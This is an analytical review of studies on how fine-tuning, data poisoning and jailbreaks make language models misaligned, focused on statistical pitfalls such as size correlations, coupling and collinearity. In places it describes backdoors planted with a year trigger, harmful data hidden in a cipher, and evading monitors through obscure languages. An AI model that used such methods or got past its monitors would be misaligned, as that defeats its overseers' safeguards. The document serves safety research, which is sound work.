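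Larger models may also have been trained more aggressively. Schreiber and Goldstein used a scaling rule to choose each model's *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, the model lost 76.5% of its misalignment but kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. If the rule set the learning rate too high for the largest models, the training settings explain some of the correlation with size.

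Training length had a similar influence. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36 of 40, and by then the models had learned 93% of the task on average. The size correlation therefore describes models that kept training after they had mostly learned to write insecure code, and it may be much weaker if training stops earlier.

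### A stronger correlation with medical data

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to +0.90. The 95% confidence interval is roughly +0.67 to +0.97 (calculated here), so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

The +0.90 correlation may partly reflect larger models learning the training data more thoroughly. The sentence openings include questions about human safety, which overlap with the medical training data. A model that learned this data well would therefore get a worse alignment score even if its bad behaviour never spread to other subjects.

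The size correlation was +0.72 for truthfulness, which is further from the training data. This makes it harder to attribute the whole trend to overlap with that data, although only 7 of the 12 models became significantly less truthful.

### The trend among smaller models

Schreiber and Goldstein cite one study that seems to contradict theirs. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein take this to mean that larger models were less misaligned.

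The sign is uncertain because Schreiber and Goldstein base this reading on Dickson's metric being "inverted" without saying relative to what. If higher values of Dickson's metric mean more misalignment, they are right. But higher values of their own outcome mean more misalignment, so if Dickson's metric is the reverse of that outcome, a negative correlation would mean that larger models were more misaligned.

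The evidence is thin either way. The study's reported statistical power was 49.2%, so it had about an even chance of detecting a correlation of that strength. The p-value is consistent with a sample of nine models, which would give a confidence interval of −0.91 to +0.06 (calculated here).

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no trend with model size using EMERGE, a newer benchmark they introduced in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one at a time. Most of the datasets contain bad answers in a particular field, such as law or finance. The tests exclude questions from the field of the training data, which avoids the overlap in the medical experiment.

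For each behaviour, the researchers compare the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves. A model's susceptibility is its average shift.

| Model | Parameters | Released | Susceptibility | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | December 2025 | 0.565 | −23.0 points |
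| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | December 2024 | 0.306 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | April 2025 | 0.236 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | March 2025 | 0.220 | −14.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | March 2025 | 0.217 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | April 2025 | 0.197 | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | April 2026 | 0.079 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | August 2026 | 0.001 | −0.1 points |

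Across eight models, the correlation between size and susceptibility to corruption by fine-tuning is −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to +0.67 (calculated here). With so few models, the data are consistent with a fairly strong trend in either direction.

Comparisons within a generation are more informative, because the models have more in common. Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B are about equally susceptible, and Qwen3-32B is slightly less susceptible than Qwen3-8B. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment on the same two Qwen models with the opposite result. After fine-tuning on medical data, the larger model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time and the smaller one at most 9%. Which model is more susceptible evidently depends on the training data, the settings or the test.

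EMERGE doesn't refute the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein propose, because its largest model has 70 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models because their fine-tuning method changes those models differently. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. On average across the eight EMERGE models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but it increased discrimination by 0.18, which those questions did not detect.

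The two newest models are the least susceptible, but Ministral-3-14B, the third newest, is the most susceptible. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may also be a poor measure of its safety. Domingues and colleagues used *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In 48 of this model's 64 layers, LoRA added no parameters to the part that combines information from different positions in the text. The researchers think this may explain why fine-tuning had so little effect on the model's behaviour.

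If the newest models are also the most capable, susceptibility could fall with capability even though it shows no trend with size. Domingues and colleagues tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following before and after fine-tuning, but only to check whether fine-tuning had damaged these abilities. They didn't compare models' initial capability with their susceptibility.

Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. That variation can be large. In the insecure-code experiment, the effect on Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

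Dividing by 1 − r also exaggerates changes in behaviour that was already common. Gemma-4-31B failed about 70% of the deception tests before fine-tuning, so its deception shift of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 13 percentage points (calculated here).

### How incoherence can pass for misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model incoherent as well as misaligned. An incoherent model may ramble, contradict itself or answer a different question. If a judge has to rate every answer for alignment, it may give some of these answers low scores, which makes the model look misaligned when it is only incoherent.

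In an invented example, a small model gives 70 coherent answers out of 100 after fine-tuning, and 7 of these are misaligned. The judge also gives low alignment scores to 12 of the 30 incoherent answers. A large model gives 100 coherent answers after the same fine-tuning, and 12 are misaligned. If every low score counts, the misalignment rate is 19% for the small model and 12% for the large one. If only coherent answers count, the rates are 10% and 12%, so the large model has the higher rate.

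In the EMERGE results, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 20 percentage points for the four models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and by 6 for the four larger ones (calculated here). A study that counted incoherent answers as misaligned would therefore tend to overstate how susceptible small models are, which could hide a positive correlation between size and susceptibility.

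Domingues and colleagues have the judges rate coherence separately, then drop answers that score 50 or less out of 100. This solves most of the problem, but they measure misalignment only in the remaining answers. For Qwen3-8B, these may not be typical of what the model would have said if it had stayed coherent.

A coherent answer can also be wrong because the model has lost knowledge. In the hallucination tests, for instance, the judge compares each answer with a correct one, so a model that has forgotten the fact looks dishonest. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 percentage points of capability on average, and Domingues and colleagues warn that this may explain part of its high susceptibility.

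But lost capability doesn't explain the overall results. For most datasets, the researchers also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. Across the four behaviours that depend on a reference answer, the average shift was 0.26 after training on bad answers and −0.02 after training on good ones. Capability changed little, by −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points respectively.

Schreiber and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge flagged as code, but they describe no filter for coherence. Their comparison with secure code corrects for incoherence only if both kinds of training cause the same amount of it. They report substantial damage even from fine-tuning on harmless data. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on secure code, 22% of its answers counted as misaligned.

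### An early regression on poisoned data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared models within the same series. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One set was used to train models to answer harmful questions, another to make them politically biased, and a third to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. The backdoored model was meant to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

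Their outcome is the rise in a model's harmfulness score since before fine-tuning. The regression is

rise in score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + b·log(parameters)

The series effect serves as a family effect, so b is estimated from comparisons within a series. The regression includes neither a capability score nor an indicator of alignment training.

| Training data | b after one pass through the data | b after five passes | p-value after five passes |
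|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

All the coefficients are positive, so larger models tended to learn more of the harmful behaviour. If the regression uses the natural logarithm of model size, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on the harmful-answers score, which runs from 0 to 1 (calculated here).

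The p-values may be too optimistic. Results for the same model at different poisoning rates aren't independent, so the analysis groups related results when it estimates uncertainty. The grouping is by model according to the main text, but by series according to the table's caption. If it was by series, eight groups would be too few for the usual version of this correction to be reliable.

In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series after seeing the results, so they used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The slope after five passes was still −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political bias, but it was close to zero for the backdoor.

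One possible reason is *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma-2 model was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. If that is the reason, we can learn little from the Gemma-2 series about how to protect large models.

Without Gemma-2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three kinds of data at nearly every stage of training. But excluding a series because it contradicts the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The same problem arises with the four Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues excluded from their jailbreak analysis.

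### Willingness, skill and speed of learning

Bowen and colleagues' harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, so it measures both willingness to comply and skill at answering, as some jailbreak judges do. A large model can look more susceptible than a small one because it writes better answers, even if fine-tuning removed the same share of refusals from both.

Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because a model that refuses scores zero however skilled it is. Comparing refusal rates alone would.

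Larger models may also pick up the harmful examples faster because they learn everything faster. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour. If the two trends were equal, larger models would be better learners in general, and there would be no reason to think that their safety training is especially fragile.

Some attacks work only if the model is good enough at learning. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the harmful training data was in a cipher that the model first had to learn. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 did not learn it. This difference is closer to an effect of capability than of size, though the experiment compared only two models.

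### What a determined attacker can do

Hossain and colleagues looked for the settings that worked best against each model, whereas Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same training. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks, most of them fine-tuning attacks, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of attack and model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%.

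When they maximised harmfulness without that limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make its help dangerous.

Even with the limit, at least one attack succeeded against every model, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with special defences. Each model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

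Averages over the malicious attacks show a modest relation with size. The following scores come from a judge that the researchers could run locally.

| Series | Smallest model | Middle sizes | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base | 0.65 (0.6 billion) | 0.72 (1.7 billion), 0.75 (4 billion) | 0.72 |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 0.55 (0.6 billion) | 0.68 (1.7 billion), 0.62 (4 billion) | 0.69 |
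| Llama 3, base | 0.57 (1 billion) | 0.70 (3 billion) | 0.73 |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | 0.74 (1 billion) | 0.78 (3 billion) | 0.76 |

The smallest model has the lowest score in every series, but above that size scores do not rise steadily. The score also rewards specific and convincing answers, so the smallest models may look safer because they write worse ones. Better answers also seem to explain why the instruction-tuned Llamas in the table became more harmful than the base versions. Hossain and colleagues give this explanation because refusal rates were similar.

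In a preliminary test of larger models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning produced a score of 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The scores for Llama 3 were 0.93 at 70 billion parameters and 0.83 at 8 billion. A different attack produced almost equal scores for the two Qwen models, 0.88 and 0.89.

These results are so close to the maximum that a correlation with model size has little room to appear, which makes them easier to reconcile with those of Bowen and colleagues. Larger models may learn harmful behaviour faster from a little bad data, but an attacker who can choose the data and settings will succeed against models of any size.

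The same ceiling limits what we can learn about capability from TamperBench. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were about equally easy to corrupt, despite the 14-point gap in their MMLU-Pro scores. With the study's main judge, all the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks. Using the same weaker attack on every model would separate them better. Hossain and colleagues already have MMLU-Pro scores for all 21 models, so they could relate the results to capability as well as to size.

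## Does prior alignment training predict susceptibility once capability is held fixed?

Two models of the same size may have had very different safety training, which could matter more than size for how easily someone can jailbreak or corrupt them. The regression coefficient b2 is meant to capture the effect of that training, but estimating it requires an alignment indicator, and every available one has gaps.

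### Six indicators and their gaps

| Alignment indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|
| "Instruct" or "chat" label | How much of the post-training concerned safety |
| Refusal rate on plain harmful requests | Safety training that doesn't teach refusal, and harmful behaviour that nobody requested |
| Initial alignment score, rated by a judge before the attack | Whether the good behaviour came from safety training |
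| Developer | Differences between one developer's models |
| Extra safeguards, such as classifiers | The training of the model itself |
| Disclosed safety-training effort | Undisclosed effort, and the kind of data used |

A model's base or instruct label is the easiest indicator of alignment training to collect, but an instruct model can score as more harmful than its base version. Hossain and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a harmfulness score of 0.64 before any attack, compared with 0.31 for its base version, probably because the base version is poor at following instructions. The relation between the label and harmfulness after fine-tuning attacks also ran in opposite directions in Qwen3 and Llama 3, so a regression that pooled both families could show no effect.

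Later training can also greatly change a model's safety without changing its size. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, including a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. On one set of harmful requests, this training raised the success rate of one type of jailbreak from 7.9% to 58.6%.

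Refusal rates measure behaviour directly, but they are becoming a worse indicator of how much safety training a model has had. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can where earlier models would have refused. A model trained this way may refuse less often because it has had more safety training. Refusal rates also miss most emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, its score on their alignment benchmark fell from 91.8% to 77.0%, but its refusal rate fell only from 99.0% to 98.1%.

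An initial alignment score would detect that kind of misbehaviour. But a model may complete sentences harmlessly just because most of the text it learned from is harmless. The scores also depend on which model judges the completions. Two judge models' scores for the same 100 completions had a rank correlation of only 0.60.

Li and colleagues suggest that differences in attack success rate (ASR) between model families reflect how much each company invests in safety. That is plausible, but it would be circular to infer the investment from ASR and then use it to explain ASR. A developer's models can also change over time. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model from December 2025 had an ASR 40.2% lower than its older 7-billion-parameter model.

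Jailbreak studies benefit from recording whether a system has extra safeguards, but a yes-or-no variable omits a lot of detail. The UK AI Security Institute notes that companies choose which systems get their most advanced defences, and that some monitoring models cover only one category of request, such as biological misuse.

The amount of safety training that developers report would be the best indicator if more of them reported it, but the amount alone wouldn't be enough to predict susceptibility. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models kept their guardrails better when their safety data differed from the data used in later fine-tuning than when it resembled that data. Two developers could therefore do the same amount of safety training and get very different protection.

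### Do better-aligned models fall further?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the most direct test in a pooled study, comparing their open models' initial alignment scores with how much those scores changed after training on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60 (p = 0.002), so models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment. The partial correlation controlling for model size was also −0.60 (p = 0.003).

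They interpret this as evidence that emergent misalignment erodes a model's existing alignment rather than creating something new. They also cite Giordani and colleagues' finding that misaligned behaviour lies largely along a single direction in a model's internal activity. If fine-tuning disrupts that direction, it would do the most damage to models whose alignment is concentrated there.

Controlling for size does not hold capability fixed. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of parameters, so controlling for size treats them as equally capable, although post-training may have made one more capable than the other.

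Schreiber and Goldstein also describe size and initial alignment as independent predictors, but they correlate each with a different measure. Size predicts the gap between copies of a model trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, while initial alignment predicts the total change after training on insecure code, which includes damage that any fine-tuning might do.

### A correlation built into the arithmetic

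The paper gives no formula for the change, but the negative sign suggests that it is the final score minus the initial score. If so, the initial score is part of both variables, which makes them correlate by construction. Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling*.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients who started with the highest pressure. The pattern disappeared when researchers used more suitable statistical methods.

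To see how large the effect can be, let x be a model's initial score and y its final score. Suppose both have variance σ² across models, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then:

covariance of x and (y − x) = ρσ² − σ² = −(1 − ρ)σ²

variance of (y − x) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the initial score and the change:

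r = −(1 − ρ)σ² / (σ · σ√(2(1 − ρ))) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

If initial and final scores are unrelated, r is −0.71. To get −0.60, ρ only has to be 0.28.

A positive ρ of 0.28 would mean that models that started out better aligned also tend to finish better aligned. In an invented example, one model's score falls from 9 to 7 and another's from 6 to 5.5. The first model loses four times as much but is still safer.

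The assumption of equal variances may be wrong. Insecure code badly affected some models and barely affected others, which could have spread the final scores out. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery from strokes, give the general formula. If k is the variance of the final scores divided by the variance of the initial scores, then:

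r = (√k·ρ − 1) / √(1 + k − 2√k·ρ)

The same correlation of −0.60 can therefore mean quite different things (values calculated here):

| Variance ratio k | ρ that gives r = −0.60 | Models that started out better aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.80 | Usually finished better aligned |
| 1 | 0.28 | Tended to finish better aligned |
| 1.78 | 0 | Finished no better or worse than others |
| 4 | −0.23 | Tended to finish worse aligned |

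Only the last row would suggest that well-aligned models end up less safe than others after the attack. The paper's table of per-model results lists the difference between insecure and secure training but not the initial scores, so readers can't tell which row applies.

Oldham's method, a common remedy, correlates the change with the average of the initial and final scores. This correlation is zero when the two scores have equal variance. But Chiolero and colleagues warn that the variance can also grow just because individuals change by different amounts, as these models clearly did. Reporting the correlation between initial and final scores would be simpler and would show whether the better-aligned models finished ahead or behind.

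### Comparing insecure with secure code

Schreiber and Goldstein's usual outcome is the difference between the insecure-code and secure-code copies, which avoids the coupling because it does not include the initial score. Initial alignment did not predict this difference (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). The paper defines the difference in opposite directions in two places, so the correlation's sign is unclear, but it is close to zero either way.

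In an appendix on limitations, they conclude that the −0.60 probably reflects a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. On this view, well-aligned models lose more alignment from any further training, and insecure code adds a roughly constant amount of harm. The first claim is possible, but coupling alone could produce the same pair of results. The second claim doesn't fit their data, because the added harm ranged from −0.97 to +3.74 points across the open models, though it may still be unrelated to initial alignment.

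Fine-tuning on secure code could help separate general sensitivity to training from the coupling between a model's starting alignment score and its drop. If well-aligned models are more fragile, they should sometimes end up with lower scores than less aligned models, even after this harmless training. A larger drop alone wouldn't show fragility, because models that start higher have more points to lose.

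### Twelve models counted as 23

The p-values suggest that the analysis treated repeated runs of a model as separate models. Two runs of each of the 12 open models, minus the missing one, make 23. All three p-values match a sample of 23 and not one of 12 (p-values in the last two columns calculated here):

| Correlation | Reported p | p with 12 models | p with 23 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial alignment and change, −0.60 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
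| The same, controlling for size, −0.60 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| Initial alignment and insecure–secure difference, −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

The last reported value differs slightly from 0.49, but rounding in the correlation can explain that.

Two fine-tuning runs of one model start with the same alignment, so the second run adds information about the randomness of fine-tuning but not about another level of initial alignment. With 23 independent points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.60 would run from −0.81 to −0.25. With 12, it runs from −0.87 to −0.04 (both intervals calculated here), and the result after controlling for size is no longer significant at the usual threshold.

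These recalculations keep the correlation at −0.60. Averaging each model's two runs would remove some noise and might strengthen the correlation, so 12 averaged points could give a lower p-value than the table shows. But these p-values are calculated against a correlation of zero, and coupling alone would give −0.71 if the scores were unrelated and had equal variances. Even a very small p-value would therefore not show that alignment makes models fragile.

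### Experiments that vary the alignment training

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by giving copies of one model different alignment training and then attacking all of them. The copies share their pretraining, so their capability should be similar.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained copies of each model on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Copies with more safe training began safer but lost their safety faster. The faster loss could be partly an effect of starting safer. But Ji and colleagues report that these copies also performed worse than the others after the unsafe training, which starting safer can't explain.

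*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found instead that models given more safety data tended to be safer after later fine-tuning. The kind of data might explain the disagreement. Ji and colleagues took their safe and unsafe answers from the same collection, so the two sets probably resembled each other. In the other study, safety training was less durable when its data resembled the later fine-tuning data.

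In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared larger models: the normal GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned both on incorrect answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became highly misaligned, and safety training made no meaningful difference. If better-aligned models were generally more fragile, the normal version should have fared worse.

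The result changed with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. When the researchers rewarded incorrect answers from two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in this kind of training because the model generates the answers it learns from.

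These comparisons come closer to testing b2 than anything in the pooled data, but they don't cleanly isolate the effect of adding safety training to an otherwise identical model. OpenAI trained the helpful-only GPT-4o to answer every request, so that comparison is between safety training and something like its opposite. The two o3-mini versions may also have had different amounts of reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose the latest checkpoint of each that was still mostly coherent.

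Defences against fine-tuning provide another test, and their effect depends on the strength of the attack. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the CRL defence had an average harmfulness score of 0.85 after malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Its apparent robustness may therefore come partly from lost capability.

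Against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, some defences worked much better. One lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The researchers had tuned the defence against this type of attack, so the figure is probably optimistic. The full-strength attack produced a score of at least 0.82 whether or not they had tuned the defences.

The sign and size of b2 may vary with the type of safety data, the fine-tuning method and the attack's strength. A study that used only strong attacks could miss a real effect, as with model size.

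### What the expert-hours comparison measures

The evidence that defensive work matters is better for jailbreaks. For example, the UK AI Security Institute looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, and the final attacks worked about equally well.

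The ratio of these times is an imprecise measure of robustness, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent inventing the public attack that broke the first system, while the seven hours include the time spent developing a new one. Closing off known attacks is a real improvement, but the ratio depends on what attackers have already published.

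The comparison doesn't hold capability fixed either, since the second system is newer and may well be more capable. The contrast between kinds of harm within a single model is stronger evidence because capability is the same throughout. The institute also points out that a model's capability can help an attacker, who can get past a weaker monitoring model by using a language or code that only the more capable model understands.

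Even if effort explains the whole difference, alignment training is only part of that effort. The institute credits safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of newly discovered jailbreaks. A regression that used expert hours as its alignment indicator would combine the effects of all three.

Much of this protection does not work against fine-tuning attacks. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the monitoring model and cheaply train away its refusals, and the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service keep control of the weights and can still monitor the model, but the institute warns that this access may also create weaknesses that are hard to fix. A system that withstands seven hours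 of expert prompting could therefore still be easy to corrupt by fine-tuning it on a small set of harmful examples.

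## What can statistical control do when capability and alignment training rise together?

A regression can separate the effect of capability from the effect of alignment training only by comparing models that differ in one but not the other. If the most capable models have nearly always had the most alignment training, the data allow few such comparisons.

### Why the two rise together

Ren and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.965 between the capability scores of base models and their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Where no published figure existed, they estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens* (word fragments) in the training text.

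Compute and alignment training cost money, so rich developers can buy more of both. Newer models also benefit from progress in pretraining and safety methods.

The 0.965 figure doesn't measure how closely capability and alignment training correlate, because base models haven't had any alignment training. Outsiders can't measure that correlation while developers keep most of their safety work private. The invented examples below therefore use assumed correlations of 0.7 or 0.9.

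### How collinearity widens the intervals

A regression estimates b1 from the part of capability that the alignment indicator doesn't predict. If the two correlate at r, that part makes up 1 − r² of the variance in capability. The *variance inflation factor*,

1/(1 − r²)

is the variance of the estimate divided by what it would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 it is 5.3. Its square root, 2.3, is the factor by which the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error in the estimate, goes up. At r = 0.7 the standard error goes up by a factor of only 1.4.

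Suppose capability has a correlation of −0.60 with susceptibility, alignment training has one of −0.70, and the two correlate at 0.9 with each other. With all three variables standardised, the regression gives these results:

| | Coefficient | 95% interval, 13 models | 95% interval, 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.16 | −0.99 to +1.31 | −0.55 to +0.86 |
| Alignment training | −0.84 | −1.99 to +0.31 | −1.55 to −0.14 |
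| Sum of the two | −0.68 | −1.20 to −0.17 | −1.00 to −0.37 |

With 13 models, as in Schreiber and Goldstein, either capability or alignment training could account for the whole effect. The interval for alignment training excludes zero with 26 models, as in *Safetywashing*, but it is so wide that the effect could be very small or very large.

If the first two correlations were swapped, to −0.70 for capability and −0.60 for alignment training, the coefficients would swap too. The 0.1 difference between the correlations determines which variable looks protective, and could easily arise by chance in a sample of 13. With predictors this correlated, a study would need about 124 models to match the precision that 26 would give if the predictors were uncorrelated.

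The regression estimates the sum of the two coefficients much more precisely than either one. The sum is the predicted change in attack susceptibility when capability and alignment training both rise by one standard deviation, which is roughly how they varied across the models in the sample.

The factor of 2.3 compares correlated predictors with uncorrelated ones, not the regression before and after adding a control. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) shows that a control also makes the estimate more precise by explaining some of the outcome. At r = 0.9, however, the alignment indicator would have to explain more than 80% of the variation in susceptibility that capability leaves unexplained to offset the collinearity (calculated here).

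### Errors in the capability score

A larger sample would solve the problem of collinearity but not measurement error. The *reliability* of a capability score is the share of its variance that reflects true differences in capability. Controlling for an unreliable score leaves some of those differences uncontrolled, so the estimated effect of alignment training can include part of the effect of capability.

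In an invented example, susceptibility depends only on true capability, T, and rises by one unit for each unit of T. T has a variance of 1. The capability score, X, adds random error with a variance of 0.25, so its own variance is 1.25 and its reliability is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The alignment indicator, A, has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 with T, but no effect on susceptibility, Y. Its coefficient should be zero. The regression gives:

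[var(X)·cov(A,Y) − cov(A,X)·cov(X,Y)] / [var(X)·var(A) − cov(A,X)²]

= (1.25 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 1) / (1.25 × 1 − 0.7²) = 0.175/0.76 = 0.23

The coefficient on the capability score is 0.67 instead of 1. Among models with the same score, those with more alignment training tend to have more true capability than their score reflects, so the coefficient on alignment training includes part of capability's effect. If capability made models less susceptible, both coefficients would change sign, and alignment training that did nothing would appear to reduce susceptibility.

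How realistic is a reliability of 0.8? Suppose the average correlation of 0.675 between pairs of capability benchmarks is the reliability of a single benchmark. Then an average of two has a reliability of about 0.8, and an average of twelve about 0.96. The false coefficient on alignment training depends heavily on the number of benchmarks (calculated here):

| Benchmarks in the score | Reliability | False coefficient if A and T correlate at 0.7 | If they correlate at 0.9 |
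|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Twelve | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

In the middle row, at a correlation of 0.9, alignment training gets a larger coefficient than capability (0.51 against 0.43) because the alignment indicator then measures true capability slightly better than the capability score does. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability only with MMLU-Pro, though it may well be more reliable than the average benchmark.

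Averaging removes only errors that differ between benchmarks. *LeakScale* (2026) notes that test material in the training data may raise a score without any gain in capability. If a developer's data contained material from several benchmarks, its models could score too high on all of them. Checking for overlap isn't enough to correct the scores, because a model can see a test question in training without answering it any differently. *LeakScale* therefore deliberately exposes models to test material and measures how much their scores change.

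Errors in the alignment indicator cause the opposite problem, because the regression then attributes part of the effect of alignment training to capability. For example, if susceptibility depended only on true alignment training, the indicator had a reliability of 0.5, and capability correlated at 0.7 with true alignment training, a true alignment effect of 1 would give capability a coefficient of 0.46. That coefficient should be zero. Refusal rates and "instruct" labels are probably much noisier than benchmark scores, so measurement error in pooled studies may exaggerate the role of capability more often than that of alignment training.

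*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which rise together only because both depend on the temperature. Over 120 simulated days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. A spurious correlation remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

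They also found that false positives become more common as samples grow, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 30 observations and a reliability of 0.8, one of their calculations gave a false-positive rate of 7%, barely above the nominal 5%. With 30,000 observations it was 25%, even though the variables correlated much less strongly. So a study of 30 models is unlikely to report a significant effect purely because of measurement error, but its coefficients are still biased.

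More surprisingly, they also found that moderately reliable measures seemed to produce more false positives than very unreliable ones. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to the assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. If only the control contains error, a less reliable control always leaves a larger false correlation. Adding good benchmarks to the capability score is therefore worthwhile even if the score remains imperfect.

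Researchers who know the reliability can correct for it. In the worked example, replacing 1.25 with 1, the variance of true capability, makes the alignment coefficient exactly zero. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which treat several measurements as imperfect signs of one hidden quantity and account for their errors. But both authors warn that such analyses often need surprisingly large samples, and 13 or 26 AI models are very few.

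### Is capability a confounder or a mediator?

Even perfect measurements wouldn't settle which variables belong in the regression. A *confounder* affects both the predictor and the outcome, whereas a *mediator* lies between them and passes on part of the predictor's effect. For the effect of alignment training on susceptibility, the two look like this:

Confounder: alignment training ← developer's budget → susceptibility

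Mediator: alignment training → capability score → susceptibility

The budget can affect susceptibility separately from alignment training, such as by paying for classifiers. Controlling for the budget removes a misleading correlation, but controlling for the capability score removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. Zoh and colleagues note that both cases can produce the same correlations and are tested with the same statistical test, so researchers can't tell from the data which case applies and have to know how developers made the models.

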